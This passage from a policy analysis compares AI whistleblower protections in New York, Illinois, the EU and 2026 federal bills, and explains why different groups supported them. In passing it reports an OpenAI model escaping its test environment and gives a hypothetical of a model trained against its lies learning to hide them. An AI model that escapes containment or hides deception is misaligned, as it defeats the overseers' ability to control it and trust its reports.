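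It is unclear who removed the clause, and the best-documented objections to the RAISE Act did not concern it. After the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, the Chamber of Progress said it would be "an eviction notice" for New York's AI start-ups, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association also called for a veto, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, opposed it as well. Jack Clark of Anthropic thought that some key definitions were too broad or unclear and that the bill put smaller companies at risk. The bill's authors replied that it applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train advanced models.

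Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that Hochul later proposed replacing much of the bill with language close to SB 53, a change AI companies had been urging. A source in Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* complained that a law meant as a floor for AI regulation would become a ceiling. Bores and Andrew Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, resisted a complete rewrite and kept its stronger accountability and liability provisions, according to the Public Press.

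AI workers probably lost little protection when the clause was dropped, because section 740 of New York's labour law is broader in most respects. New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* protects current and former employees of any employer, as well as individuals who work as independent contractors. They may report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The danger does not have to threaten a minimum number of people or come from a particular kind of accident.

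Section 740 would therefore protect the evaluator, the sales engineer and the freelance tester if they worked in New York. They could report to a supervisor or to almost any public body, including Congress, a court, a regulator or the police. The section also protects workers who object to a dangerous practice or refuse to take part in it. Unlike the lost clause, it does not expressly cover unpaid advisers.

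Before going to a public body, New York workers must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to correct the problem. They can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, if a minor's welfare or someone's physical safety is at risk, or if they reasonably believe that the employer would destroy or hide evidence or that the supervisor already knows and will not act. A worker who went straight to Letitia James's reporting portal without meeting any of these conditions could lose protection. California does not require covered employees to tell a supervisor first.

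Under section 740, a worker who suffers retaliation has two years to sue and can have a jury trial. The court may order reinstatement, lost pay and benefits, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000 and, if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously, punitive damages. But section 740 does not set the heavy burden of proof that SB 53 places on employers. Employers can defend themselves by showing that they acted for another reason, and a court may order the worker to pay the employer's legal fees if the claim had no basis in law or fact.

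This law could protect many of the people California excludes, but most frontier AI staff work in California. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* reported that advocates considered a federal law necessary even while the original clause was still in the New York bill.

### Illinois copies the clause without its remedies

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill had broad bipartisan support in the legislature and the approval of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026) reported that the state Senate passed it 52 to 5. Democrats held 40 of the 59 seats, so at least 12 Republicans must have voted for it. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen,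 also calls it bipartisan in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Senators were voting on the whole bill, including independent audits of large developers, so the result is weaker evidence of support for whistleblower protection in particular than California's vote on the narrower SB 53.

Most of the whistleblower clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows SB 53 almost word for word. It protects the same group of safety employees, uses the same threshold of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage, and requires the same notices and anonymous internal reporting channel. Employees may also report to the state's emergency management agency.

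But Illinois left out the provisions that help an employee win in court. SB 315 contains no rule on lawyers' fees, no special burden of proof and no temporary court orders for whistleblowers. It also states that it creates no private right to sue. The bill lets the Attorney General seek civil penalties for failures such as missing audits and unreported incidents, but not for retaliation, and the clause that forbids retaliation states no consequence of its own.

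A worker would therefore have to rely on Illinois's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 amends to cover reports of violations of the new AI law. The Act already covers reports of substantial and specific dangers as well as violations, and employees may make them to a government agency, a supervisor, a company officer or a board member. It has no casualty threshold and does not require employees to tell their employer first.

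Under this Act, the evaluator and the sales engineer could report the nerve-agent instructions. The tester from Bullock and Arnold's example could also make a report, even if a human would direct the cyberattacks. The freelance tester would first have to show that they count as an employee. The AI clause adds notices, the anonymous channel and a ban on contracts that block reports, but the general Act matters far more to an employee who has already suffered retaliation.

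SB 315 also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts "any covered employee report made under Section 30" from the state's freedom of information law, but the whistleblower clause is Section 20. Section 30 concerns other legal duties and does not provide for any reports. A court would probably correct such an obvious mistake, but employees who want their reports kept out of public records would be safer if the legislature corrected it first. Unlike California, Illinois does not require a yearly summary of employees' reports.

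| Law | Who it protects | What they may report | To whom | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can act | Lawsuit, lawyers' fees, temporary court orders, heavy burden of proof on employer |
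| California, general statute | All employees | Violations of any law, including SB 53 | Any government agency, managers, colleagues who can act | Lawsuit, lawyers' fees, penalty of up to $10,000 |
| New York, section 740 | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Violations; any substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisor first, with exceptions; then any public body | Reinstatement, lost pay, lawyers' fees, penalty of up to $10,000, sometimes punitive damages |
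| Illinois, SB 315 | Same employees as SB 53 | Same dangers as SB 53; violations of SB 315 | Same as SB 53, plus the state emergency agency | No private lawsuit and no stated penalty for retaliation |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | All employees | Violations; any substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | Government agencies, supervisors, officers, board members | Lawsuit under the general Act |

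### The European Union's channel

In November 2025, the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an encrypted online channel for anonymous reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. The EU's whistleblower directive did not cover these breaches until August 2, 2026, so people who used the channel earlier could count on its protection only if their report also concerned another law the directive covered. The directive protects contractors as well as employees and, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, extends to family members, which could matter to couples who both work in AI. It covers only breaches of law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. An employee who thinks a developer has ignored such a risk will therefore often be able to report a breach.

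## Whistleblower clauses in the federal AI bills of 2026

By the summer of 2026 Grassley's bill had spent a year in committee, and members of Congress had begun writing much broader AI legislation. Supporters of whistleblower protection could now try to include it in one of these larger bills, but such a bill would also deal with audits, safety standards or state law, and could fail because of any of them.

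### An amendment to the defence bill

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed Senate amendment 6115, which would amend the annual defence bill to include protections nearly identical to those in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than 60 years, so senators often try to attach proposals that would struggle to get floor time on their own. Sayidali and colleagues thought the defence bill gave the protections their best chance of reaching a vote.

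Most amendments to the defence bill never get a vote of their own. Senators file hundreds of them, and the bill's managers usually gather the uncontroversial ones into a package that the Senate adopts together. A single senator can often keep an amendment out of that package, sometimes for reasons unrelated to its content. Negotiators from the two chambers can also remove an amendment that the Senate has adopted.

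In late August, Sayidali and colleagues were still suggesting improvements to the amendment, which would give AI workers a federal right to report dangers that break no law. It is unclear whether the Senate has voted on it since, or whether the year's final defence bill will include it. Its omission would be weak evidence of opposition, because an amendment can be dropped without anyone voting against it.

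### A narrower clause in the Great American AI Act

Also in June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text that legislators publish for comment before introducing a bill. Both had supported whistleblowers before. Obernolte had introduced the House companion to Grassley's bill, and Trahan had pressed OpenAI over its exit agreements.

The draft was a compromise between Obernolte and Trahan. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) recounts that Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would agree to override state AI laws. Trahan accepted a three-year override in return for new federal rules, and wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. The rules would require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, report serious incidents, and hire federally licensed independent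 auditors.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the draft's whistleblower clause forbids AI companies to retaliate against employees or independent contractors who lawfully report a violation of federal AI law. A worker who won a retaliation claim would get their job back, double back pay with interest, compensatory damages and legal costs, much as under Grassley's bill. Sayidali and colleagues also credit the draft with protecting internal and external reports and with keeping workers' claims out of forced arbitration.

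But the clause protects only reports of violations, while Grassley's bill also covers reports of a substantial and specific danger. Obernolte had sponsored that broader wording a year earlier, so it is unclear why he and Trahan did not use it.

Bullock called the lack of effective whistleblower protection "a serious defect" in the draft. He argued that state laws already protect employees who report violations, including in California, where most of the relevant employees work, so duplicating that protection adds little.

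This criticism is mostly right about employees, but less so about contractors. Neither SB 53 nor California's general whistleblower statute covers freelance testers, but the draft would give them a federal claim. Bullock still thought a flawed clause was slightly better than no federal protection, and reported that Trahan's office had signalled it might fix the problem.

*The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took a more favourable view, describing the whistleblower protections as the strongest provision in the draft and noting that they cover the whole industry. An engineer at a small company would therefore have the same right to report a violation as one at OpenAI. The rules on safety frameworks and audits, by contrast, apply only to large frontier developers, roughly those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

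The two judgements are compatible because the post compares the clause with the rest of the draft, while Bullock compares it with Grassley's bill and state law, and because a clause can cover every AI company but protect few of the warnings that staff most need to give.

Few federal laws today are specifically about AI, but the draft's other rules would give workers more violations to report. As under SB 53, a large developer that ignored its own safety framework would be breaking the law. But the clause would not protect the safety evaluator in the nerve-agent example if the company had fully followed its framework.

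### Whether California's protection would survive

SB 53 protects that evaluator now. Whether it would still do so under the draft depends on the three-year override of state law, which Obernolte's office calls "federalization". During that time, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. The override would not affect laws of general applicability, judge-made remedies, or laws on how people use and deploy AI.

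The sponsors apparently expected the new federal clause to replace the state ones. According to a document from Trahan's office quoted by Roll Call (2026), the draft would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The document listed whistleblower protection among the standards that "can be better implemented at the federal level". The Future of Privacy Forum expected the override of state law to affect those three laws most.

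The wording of the override leaves more doubt. Bullock noted that no existing federal override uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so no precedent settles what it means. He expected courts to look at what a state law does in practice as well as what it says. The Supreme Court did this in *National Meat Association v. Harris*, where it struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law reserved for federal regulation.

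This approach might keep the whistleblower clause in force even if SB 53's transparency rules were invalidated. The clause only limits how a developer may treat an employee who has given a warning, and does not require the developer to train, test or release a model differently. California also placed the clause in its Labor Code, apart from the transparency rules.

A company could reasonably answer that the draft defines development to include evaluating a model and deciding before release whether it is safe enough, and that SB 53's clause protects the people who do that work. The clause also applies only to frontier developers, so it is not a law of general applicability. The company could cite the statement from Trahan's office as evidence of the sponsors' intent.

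The argument that SB 53's protection would survive looks somewhat stronger, but the evaluator would have to decide whether to speak before any court had ruled. If the company won, then until the override expired, a California employee who reported a danger that broke no law would lose that protection and have no federal equivalent. Employees would also lose SB 53's anonymous internal reporting channel and annual notice of their rights, neither of which the draft requires, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

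Workers in New York and Illinois would fare better, because those states protect reports of dangers in laws that apply to every industry, and the draft would not override such laws. The override would therefore do the most harm in California, where most frontier AI staff work. The state's legislature could probably avoid this by extending its general whistleblower statute to reports of dangers.

### The FRONTIER Act drops the clause

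On July 23, seven weeks after the discussion draft, six House members, three from each party and including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced the central part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. The bill added a power to suspend a dangerous model and narrowed the override of state law, but reportedly dropped the whistleblower clause. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists model cards, risk frameworks, audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments, but does not mention whistleblowers.

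One of the bill's sponsors, Erin Houchin of Indiana, cited the OpenAI model that had just escaped its test environment and said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill would require developers to report serious incidents and would reportedly let members of the public do so too. An employee could therefore tell the government about an escape that the company had concealed, but the bill would not stop the company from firing that employee.

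The sponsors may have dropped the clause to make the bill easier to pass. They also removed the draft's sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. Obernolte's earlier whistleblower bill had gone to the House Committee on Education and the Workforce. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act went to two other committees, the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. A clause on retaliation could have brought in a third committee, which might have delayed the bill further. This is only a guess, but it would explain why two supporters of whistleblower protection introduced a bill without it.

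The bill would probably weaken California's whistleblower protection less than the June draft would. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, the bill would override state obligations on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. A ban on punishing employees for warnings does not obviously fall under any of these. A California safety evaluator might therefore be better off under a federal bill with no whistleblower clause than under one with a narrow clause and a broad override.

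| Worker in California, and what they report | State law today | With amendment 6115 | With the June draft | With the July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator: catastrophic danger, no violation | Protected by SB 53 | Protected by SB 53; federal claim if the company failed to respond appropriately | Uncertain | Probably still protected by SB 53 |
| Sales engineer: the same danger, no violation | Not protected | Protected if the company failed to respond appropriately | Not protected | Not protected |
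| Freelance tester: violation of a federal AI law | Not protected | Protected | Protected | Not protected |

### What people objected to

Critics of the June draft focused on issues other than whistleblower protections. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Roll Call described immediate pushback against the draft's override of state law. House Democrats' AI commission thought the draft too weak for the scale of the problem. Bullock wanted Congress to pass a similar bill, but thought this one would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws, including some on child safety.

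Overriding state AI laws had been contentious for a year by then. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Any bill that combined whistleblower protections with another override would therefore include one of the most disputed ideas in AI policy.

The whistleblower clause had little effect on some groups' positions. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, objected mainly to the override in the June draft. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the group backed the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors narrowed the override, even though the bill had by then lost the whistleblower clause.

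In September, advocacy groups ranging from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies set out what they wanted from the Senate in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason for Congress to act. Their minimum demands were binding safety standards, independent evaluations and freedom for states to go further. They listed whistleblower protections separately, among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". One signatory, Encode AI, had co-sponsored SB 53, so the ranking probably reflects priorities rather than doubts about protecting whistleblowers.

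Senators were meanwhile working on other AI bills. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and again override state laws. According to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), Josh Hawley, an original co-sponsor of Grassley's bill, was pressing congressional leaders for a vote on a different AI bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal.

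Few AI bills of any kind were advancing. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Grassley's bill had not even cleared committee, but this is common and does not show that anyone was blocking it.

The public objections to the two texts were mainly about state law and the strength of federal rules, and Bullock complained that the whistleblower clause protected too little. Some people may have opposed the protection itself without saying so publicly. AI companies lobbied against whistleblower provisions in earlier laws, and legislators narrowed SB 53's clause late in private negotiations. Somebody could have asked Obernolte and Trahan to leave out reports of lawful dangers, or to drop the clause in July.

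### The bills of late 2026

By early December, three more ambitious proposals were before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so SB 53's whistleblower clause would remain in force under all three.

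It is less clear whether any of them would add federal protection. Hashim and colleagues discuss testing, licensing and liability but not whistleblowers. Three House members, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), does not mention whistleblowers either. This is only weak evidence that the bills lack a whistleblower clause, since a short announcement can easily omit one, but it suggests that whistleblower protection was not a main selling point.

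The SAFE AI Act would set binding safety standards and place government evaluators inside AI companies. The standards would make more dangerous conduct illegal, so staff could report more of it even under a law that protects only reports of violations. Such a law would still not protect reports of dangers that the standards do not address.

The government's evaluators would presumably be federal employees, whom the law already protects when they report a substantial and specific danger. A company engineer might see the same test result and have no such protection. Hashim and colleagues add that most of the Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

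Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act rely on independent organisations to test models. Employees who talk to such organisations may end up in a dispute with their employer, as Tomek Korbak did with OpenAI over his communications with METR. A bill that depends on outside evaluators would work better if it protected these employees.

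The White House has so far relied on voluntary commitments, including its September 2026 accord with AI companies. Its AI task force has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, Hashim and colleagues report. A fired worker generally cannot sue to enforce a promise their employer made to the government about how it treats staff. Only a statute or the worker's own contract would reliably give them a claim.

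### What lapses in January 2027

The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill that has not become law lapses then. That includes Grassley's bill, its House companion, the July FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the bill to protect people who report to the FTC. Sponsors can reintroduce the same texts, but each would get a new number and start again in committee. The deadline affects the SAFE AI Act less because it is still a discussion draft. Amendment 6115 survives only if it becomes law as part of the defence bill. SB 53 and the other state laws stay in force because Congress has not overridden them.

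Democrats will control Congress from January, as Hashim and colleagues note, and will therefore decide which bills get hearings and votes. This helps Trahan, Schiff and the Democratic co-sponsors of Grassley's bill. Grassley, who has chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, will be in the minority, as will Obernolte's party in the House.

Republican sponsors will still matter because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump can veto whatever passes. Grassley's bill already has Republican sponsors in both chambers. Of the three proposals from late 2026, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte about the revised FRONTIER Act, but he has not formally joined it.

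Removing the override of state law may make that harder, since the override was what Obernolte had sought from a compromise. But it also makes a whistleblower clause much safer to add, because even one as narrow as the clause in the June draft would then give some workers new rights without removing existing ones.

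## Why the supporters agreed, and how far

Supporters of whistleblower protection at AI companies gave very different reasons. Some wanted Congress to learn what the companies know, some wanted to strengthen workers against their employers, and others hoped to get information about AI without creating a regulator. They therefore endorsed different texts, and no single law could satisfy all their conditions.

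### Oversight, free speech and national security

Senator Chuck Grassley founded the Senate Whistleblower Protection Caucus and supported whistleblowers long before AI became an issue. Gantt counts more than 30 senators from both parties in the caucus. In remarks his office published in 2025, Grassley called whistleblowers "patriotic Americans" who want the government to obey the law and spend taxpayers' money as Congress intended. He said AI insiders had already come to him with complaints.

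He also called restrictive NDAs "a violation of free speech". This was more a moral complaint than a legal one, because the First Amendment limits the government and not private employers. Grassley then reassured businesses that his bill would not end their right to confidentiality, and described the government as "legitimately a referee within the free enterprise system". Sayidali and colleagues would go further and penalise silencing contracts themselves.

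It is harder to tell what Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn wanted, because the announcement of the bill from Senator Chris Coons's office quotes neither of them. Hawley had heard from insiders in September 2024, when he and Richard Blumenthal led a Judiciary Committee hearing with four witnesses who had held senior posts at technology companies, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The two senators had published a framework for AI legislation a year earlier, and Hawley has since pressed for a vote on another AI bill. He probably sees whistleblower protection as one part of a tougher approach to AI companies. It is hard to infer Blackburn's reasons from her co-sponsorship alone.

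Obernolte said that protecting people who report AI security vulnerabilities is "a matter of national security", according to Hansen in the trade publication MeriTalk. That reason fits the bill's clause on theft by foreign entities. Groups with quite different politics made the same argument for Grassley's bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI wanted "legitimate national security concerns" to reach regulators. *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill* (Schweller, 2025) quotes Stephen Kohn's complaint that companies were rushing out unsafe technology at the expense of national security.

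In California, where Encode AI co-sponsored SB 53, Scott Wiener presented the bill as a response to a federal administration that was "shredding the guardrails", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). That argument would have done little to help Grassley win Republican votes. Advocates choose arguments to suit their audience, so the texts they accepted or criticised are better evidence of their motives than the reasons they gave in public.

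### Employers' power and present-day harms

Democrats and labour groups talked more about what companies hide and how they treat their staff. Coons said he had long worried about "how much more tech companies know" about the risks of their products than regulators, researchers and the public do. He linked the AI bill to his earlier proposal to give outsiders access to information held by technology companies.

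Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team, said at the 2024 hearing that a person considering whistleblowing is alone "against a company making a ton of money", with lawyers ready to exploit the smallest mistake. Google had fired her after she protested the dismissal of a colleague, Timnit Gebru, who had written about the environmental costs of AI. Mitchell said in 2023 that she had been terrified that she would never work in technology again.

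The National Employment Law Project and Working Partnerships USA, which both campaign on workers' rights, could support Grassley's bill for the same reasons they would support protection for warehouse staff. Those reasons don't depend on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

Some critics of AI were concerned about the harms it already causes. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* cited evidence that AI magnifies stereotypes and bias. Gantt gave the example of chatbots that encourage emotional attachment and contribute to psychotic episodes. An employee who discovered that a chatbot was doing this could report it as a danger to public health under Grassley's federal bill, but the harm would probably fall short of the catastrophic risk that SB 53 requires. These critics therefore have a strong reason to prefer Grassley's bill.

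Even that bill would help them only partly. A hiring system that rejects qualified applicants because of their race is not obviously a danger to public health or safety, so an employee would have to report it as a breach of federal discrimination law. A bias that no federal law forbids might not qualify.

### Safety advocates and the 22-group letter

AI safety advocates cared most about dangers that break no law. SB 53's sponsors and their allies told the California committee that in established industries a serious hazard usually violates some rule, so the people who report it already have protection. AI had few such rules, so the sponsors wanted to extend "essentially the same protections" to people who warn of catastrophe or report false statements about a company's safety practices.

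Daniel Kokotajlo gave an example in *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an interview recorded in 2024 for the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Suppose a company discovers that a model it trained to be honest sometimes lies. Staff could collect the known lies, train the model against them and continue once they detect no more. The model might then be honest, or it might just be better at hiding its lies. An employee who feared it was still lying could not point to any broken law. Kokotajlo wanted that employee to be able to ask government experts for a second opinion, perhaps through an anonymous hotline, so that a few executives with a financial interest would not decide alone.

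Whistleblower organisations supported the bill because Congress had protected workers in one industry after another, but not in AI. Jacklyn DeMar of The Anti-Fraud Coalition wanted the bill to protect investors as well as public safety.

These groups came together in 2025, when 22 organisations wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican whose committee has jurisdiction over Grassley's bill. They argued that insiders, "rather than regulators", had consistently been among the first to warn about new technologies, and that insiders' disclosures often concerned conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". The groups therefore endorsed the most disputed part of the bill as well as the general idea of protecting whistleblowers.

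Senator Chuck Grassley's office published the list of signatories. It includes whistleblower organisations such as the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project and The Signals Network. The AI policy groups Encode AI, the Secure AI Project and Americans for Responsible Innovation also signed. So did the two labour groups, consumer groups, digital rights groups such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, and youth groups such as the Young People's Alliance.

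No AI company or free-market think tank signed the letter. It is good evidence that people worried about jobs, privacy, fraud or human extinction could support the same text. But most of the groups that signed already wanted closer scrutiny of technology companies, so the letter shows little about support on the right. The evidence for that support comes from the bill's Republican sponsors and a handful of commentators.

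### What the sceptics of regulation accepted

The evidence about one of those commentators, Martin Casado, is second-hand. Bullock and Arnold wrote that he had "reacted favorably" to bills like SB 53, but they did not quote him or mention any conditions. They wrote this in June 2025, before SB 53 gained its transparency rules, so his reaction does not show that he supported the law California eventually passed, or Grassley's bill. According to the San Francisco Public Press, his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, helped fund a political group that tried to weaken New York's RAISE Act, though his opinion may differ from his firm's.

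Dean Ball's position is much better documented. He had opposed SB 1047, and a few weeks after Governor Newsom vetoed it, he and Kokotajlo published a joint article in Time. The Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank Ball worked with, reposted it as *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). The two still disagreed about SB 1047 as a whole, but they wrote that its whistleblower protections, including those for reports of "extreme risks", had ended up "reasonably close to the ideal". So Ball accepted protection for reporting at least some dangers that don't involve breaking the law.

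Ball's reasons included distrust of government as well as of companies. He told The Cognitive Revolution that rules often worsen the problem they are meant to fix, and that regulation draws companies and officials too close together. He expected the government to inspect AI models poorly. He thought public information about AI, which whistleblowers could help keep accurate, was a less risky way to hold companies to their promises.

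He said a worker could rarely prove a serious claim without revealing company secrets, so the law should protect private reports to a body such as the Department of Justice, but not publication of a company's intellectual property. Kokotajlo agreed, although four months earlier he had signed the right-to-warn letter, which asked companies not to punish staff who went public with confidential information as a last resort. The two positions are compatible if the letter concerned voluntary promises and the later position concerned law, but the request to legislators was clearly smaller.

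The interviewer asked whether the law would give companies a reason to find and remove potential whistleblowers. Ball admitted this was a difficult problem. He guessed that about 250 people matter at the leading companies, and was betting that many of them had integrity and that their employers could not do without them. Kokotajlo thought companies might well push potential whistleblowers out or exclude them from important decisions, but still considered the protections worth having.

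A less friendly sceptic wrote *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post published shortly before the legislature's final vote. The post objected to the court orders that workers who allege retaliation can seek under SB 53. A court can grant one on "reasonable cause", and it stays in force while the company appeals. The post called this a "layoff shield" because an employee who expected to lose their job could make a weak claim, freeze the dismissal for months and press for a settlement.

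SB 53 limits this tactic more than the post suggested. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated, so a court has to see some connection between the report and the dismissal. The version of the bill that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in April also let a company discipline or dismiss the employee for unrelated conduct. But an employee who loses their job in a general layoff has usually done nothing wrong, so this exception might not help the company, and the objection still has some force in that case.

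The post also warned that quarterly reports to directors would give lawyers a paper trail to use in unrelated lawsuits against the company. Companies might then write the reports to protect themselves rather than to improve safety. The author still wanted to keep the whistleblower protections, but with narrower court orders, a way to recover costs from people who bring meritless claims, and legal privilege for the internal reports.

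The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, approved of the whistleblower clause in Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft. It noted that the clause had "a narrower focus" than similar state proposals. Cato thought this made it harder for disgruntled employees to use an accusation to avoid being laid off or fired.

The clause leaves out dangers that break no law, but it covers far more workers than SB 53 does. Limiting it to violations of law does not remove the risk of abuse, since a disgruntled employee can invent a violation as easily as a danger. But a court can check an alleged violation against the text of a law, which makes a baseless claim easier to dismiss.

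Charlie Bullock had called the same limit a serious defect because it meant the clause largely repeated state law. Cato's approval shows that libertarians can accept a federal whistleblower clause, but not that they would accept the one the 22 groups wanted.

### The argument for any level of risk

Bullock and Arnold tried to show that people should support whistleblower protection "however concerned or unconcerned" they are about AI. Employees often learn of wrongdoing or danger before the government does, but fear of retaliation keeps some of them quiet. A ban on retaliation reduces that fear. Grassley's bill only requires companies not to punish people who lawfully report. It doesn't require licences or extra tests, and it doesn't delay model releases.

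Steve Newman, a supporter of SB 53, made a similar point in a statement that Encode published. He said that "reasonable people can disagree about many aspects of AI policy," but that whistleblower protections provide information without interfering with innovation. His claim about innovation is a little less true of SB 53, which also requires notices, an anonymous reporting channel and regular reports to directors.

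Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, extended the argument to other policies. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation now but to build the staff, legal powers and sources of information they would need to regulate well later. They wrote that optimists and pessimists may disagree about how to use that capacity, "but they should agree on building it". Their essay assumes a real possibility that AI will transform society within about ten years. Bullock and Arnold's argument does not depend on this, because workers could also report fraud, theft and other ordinary lawbreaking.

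A calculation with invented numbers shows how the argument works. Suppose one person thinks there is a 1% chance each year that an AI company is hiding a problem that would cause $1 billion in harm. Another thinks the chance is 5% and the harm $100 billion. Both believe the law would raise the chance of a timely report by 10 percentage points, and that a report would prevent the harm half the time. The law would then prevent 5% of the expected harm. Both also expect the law to cost companies $200,000 a year for legal advice and $100,000 for a couple of weak claims, or $300,000 in total.

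| Illustrative figures, per year | Low-risk view | High-risk view |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious hidden problem | 1% | 5% |
| Harm if it happens | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected harm without the law | $10 million | $5 billion |
| Harm prevented by the law (5%) | $500,000 | $250 million |
| Cost of the law | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Net benefit | $200,000 | $249.7 million |

The two people disagree about the expected harm by a factor of 500, but both should support the law. The low-risk person expects only a small net benefit, though, and it depends on the estimate of costs. If employees used the law as a shield against layoffs and brought ten weak claims a year at $500,000 each, the law would cost $5.2 million. The low-risk person would then expect a net loss of $4.7 million, while the high-risk person would still expect a gain of about $245 million. Even one weak claim a year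 at that price would change the low-risk person's mind. This is why sceptics focused so much on court orders and disgruntled employees, which safety advocates could treat as details. How often whistleblower laws attract such claims is a factual question, and experience in other industries is the best guide.

Both people's results depend on the assumption that the law produces extra reports. If a clause only repeated rights that workers already had, it might produce no new reports, and both would lose $300,000 a year. Bullock made a similar complaint about the June draft. On these figures, a very narrow clause is a poor bargain even for the optimist, unless it also reduces the number of weak claims.

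The calculation also assumes that the government would use a report well. Cato gave a recent reason to doubt this. In June 2026 the government barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after what Cato called an unclear and debatable evaluation of an alleged safety vulnerability. Anthropic found the order so complex that it suspended access for all its customers. A whistleblower's report could lead to a similar order, whether or not one led to this order. Suppose that reports led the government to block a harmless model once a century on average, costing $1 billion each time. That would add $10 million a year to the law's cost, 20 times the benefit the low-risk person expects from it.

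So the argument holds for most levels of risk, but not all. Someone who expects almost no hidden harm should support the law only if its downsides, including government mistakes, are close to zero.

### Other explanations for the agreement

People may also have agreed for reasons that have little to do with AI. Grassley's caucus shows that many senators already supported whistleblowers in general, and the National Whistleblower Center had campaigned for them in other industries. This existing support probably explains much of why the coalition formed so quickly. These supporters are no less sincere, but they might not back safety advocates on other AI policies.

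Support also required little commitment, at least in Congress. Senators could cosponsor Grassley's bill without having to vote on it or explain themselves to companies in their states. The National Whistleblower Center described the bill as active but stalled in committee, and asked members of Congress to state their positions in a survey.

State legislators did have to vote. In California, the slim version of SB 53 passed its first committee 13 to 0, and the Senate Judiciary Committee had received no timely letters of opposition by April 2025. The unanimous Senate vote that followed is hard to dismiss as an empty gesture. But a Colorado whistleblower bill with no other AI rules, which would have protected reasonable warnings about public safety, cleared a House committee in March 2025 and went no further, according to Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can’t Carry the Burden of Regulating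 Industry* (2025).

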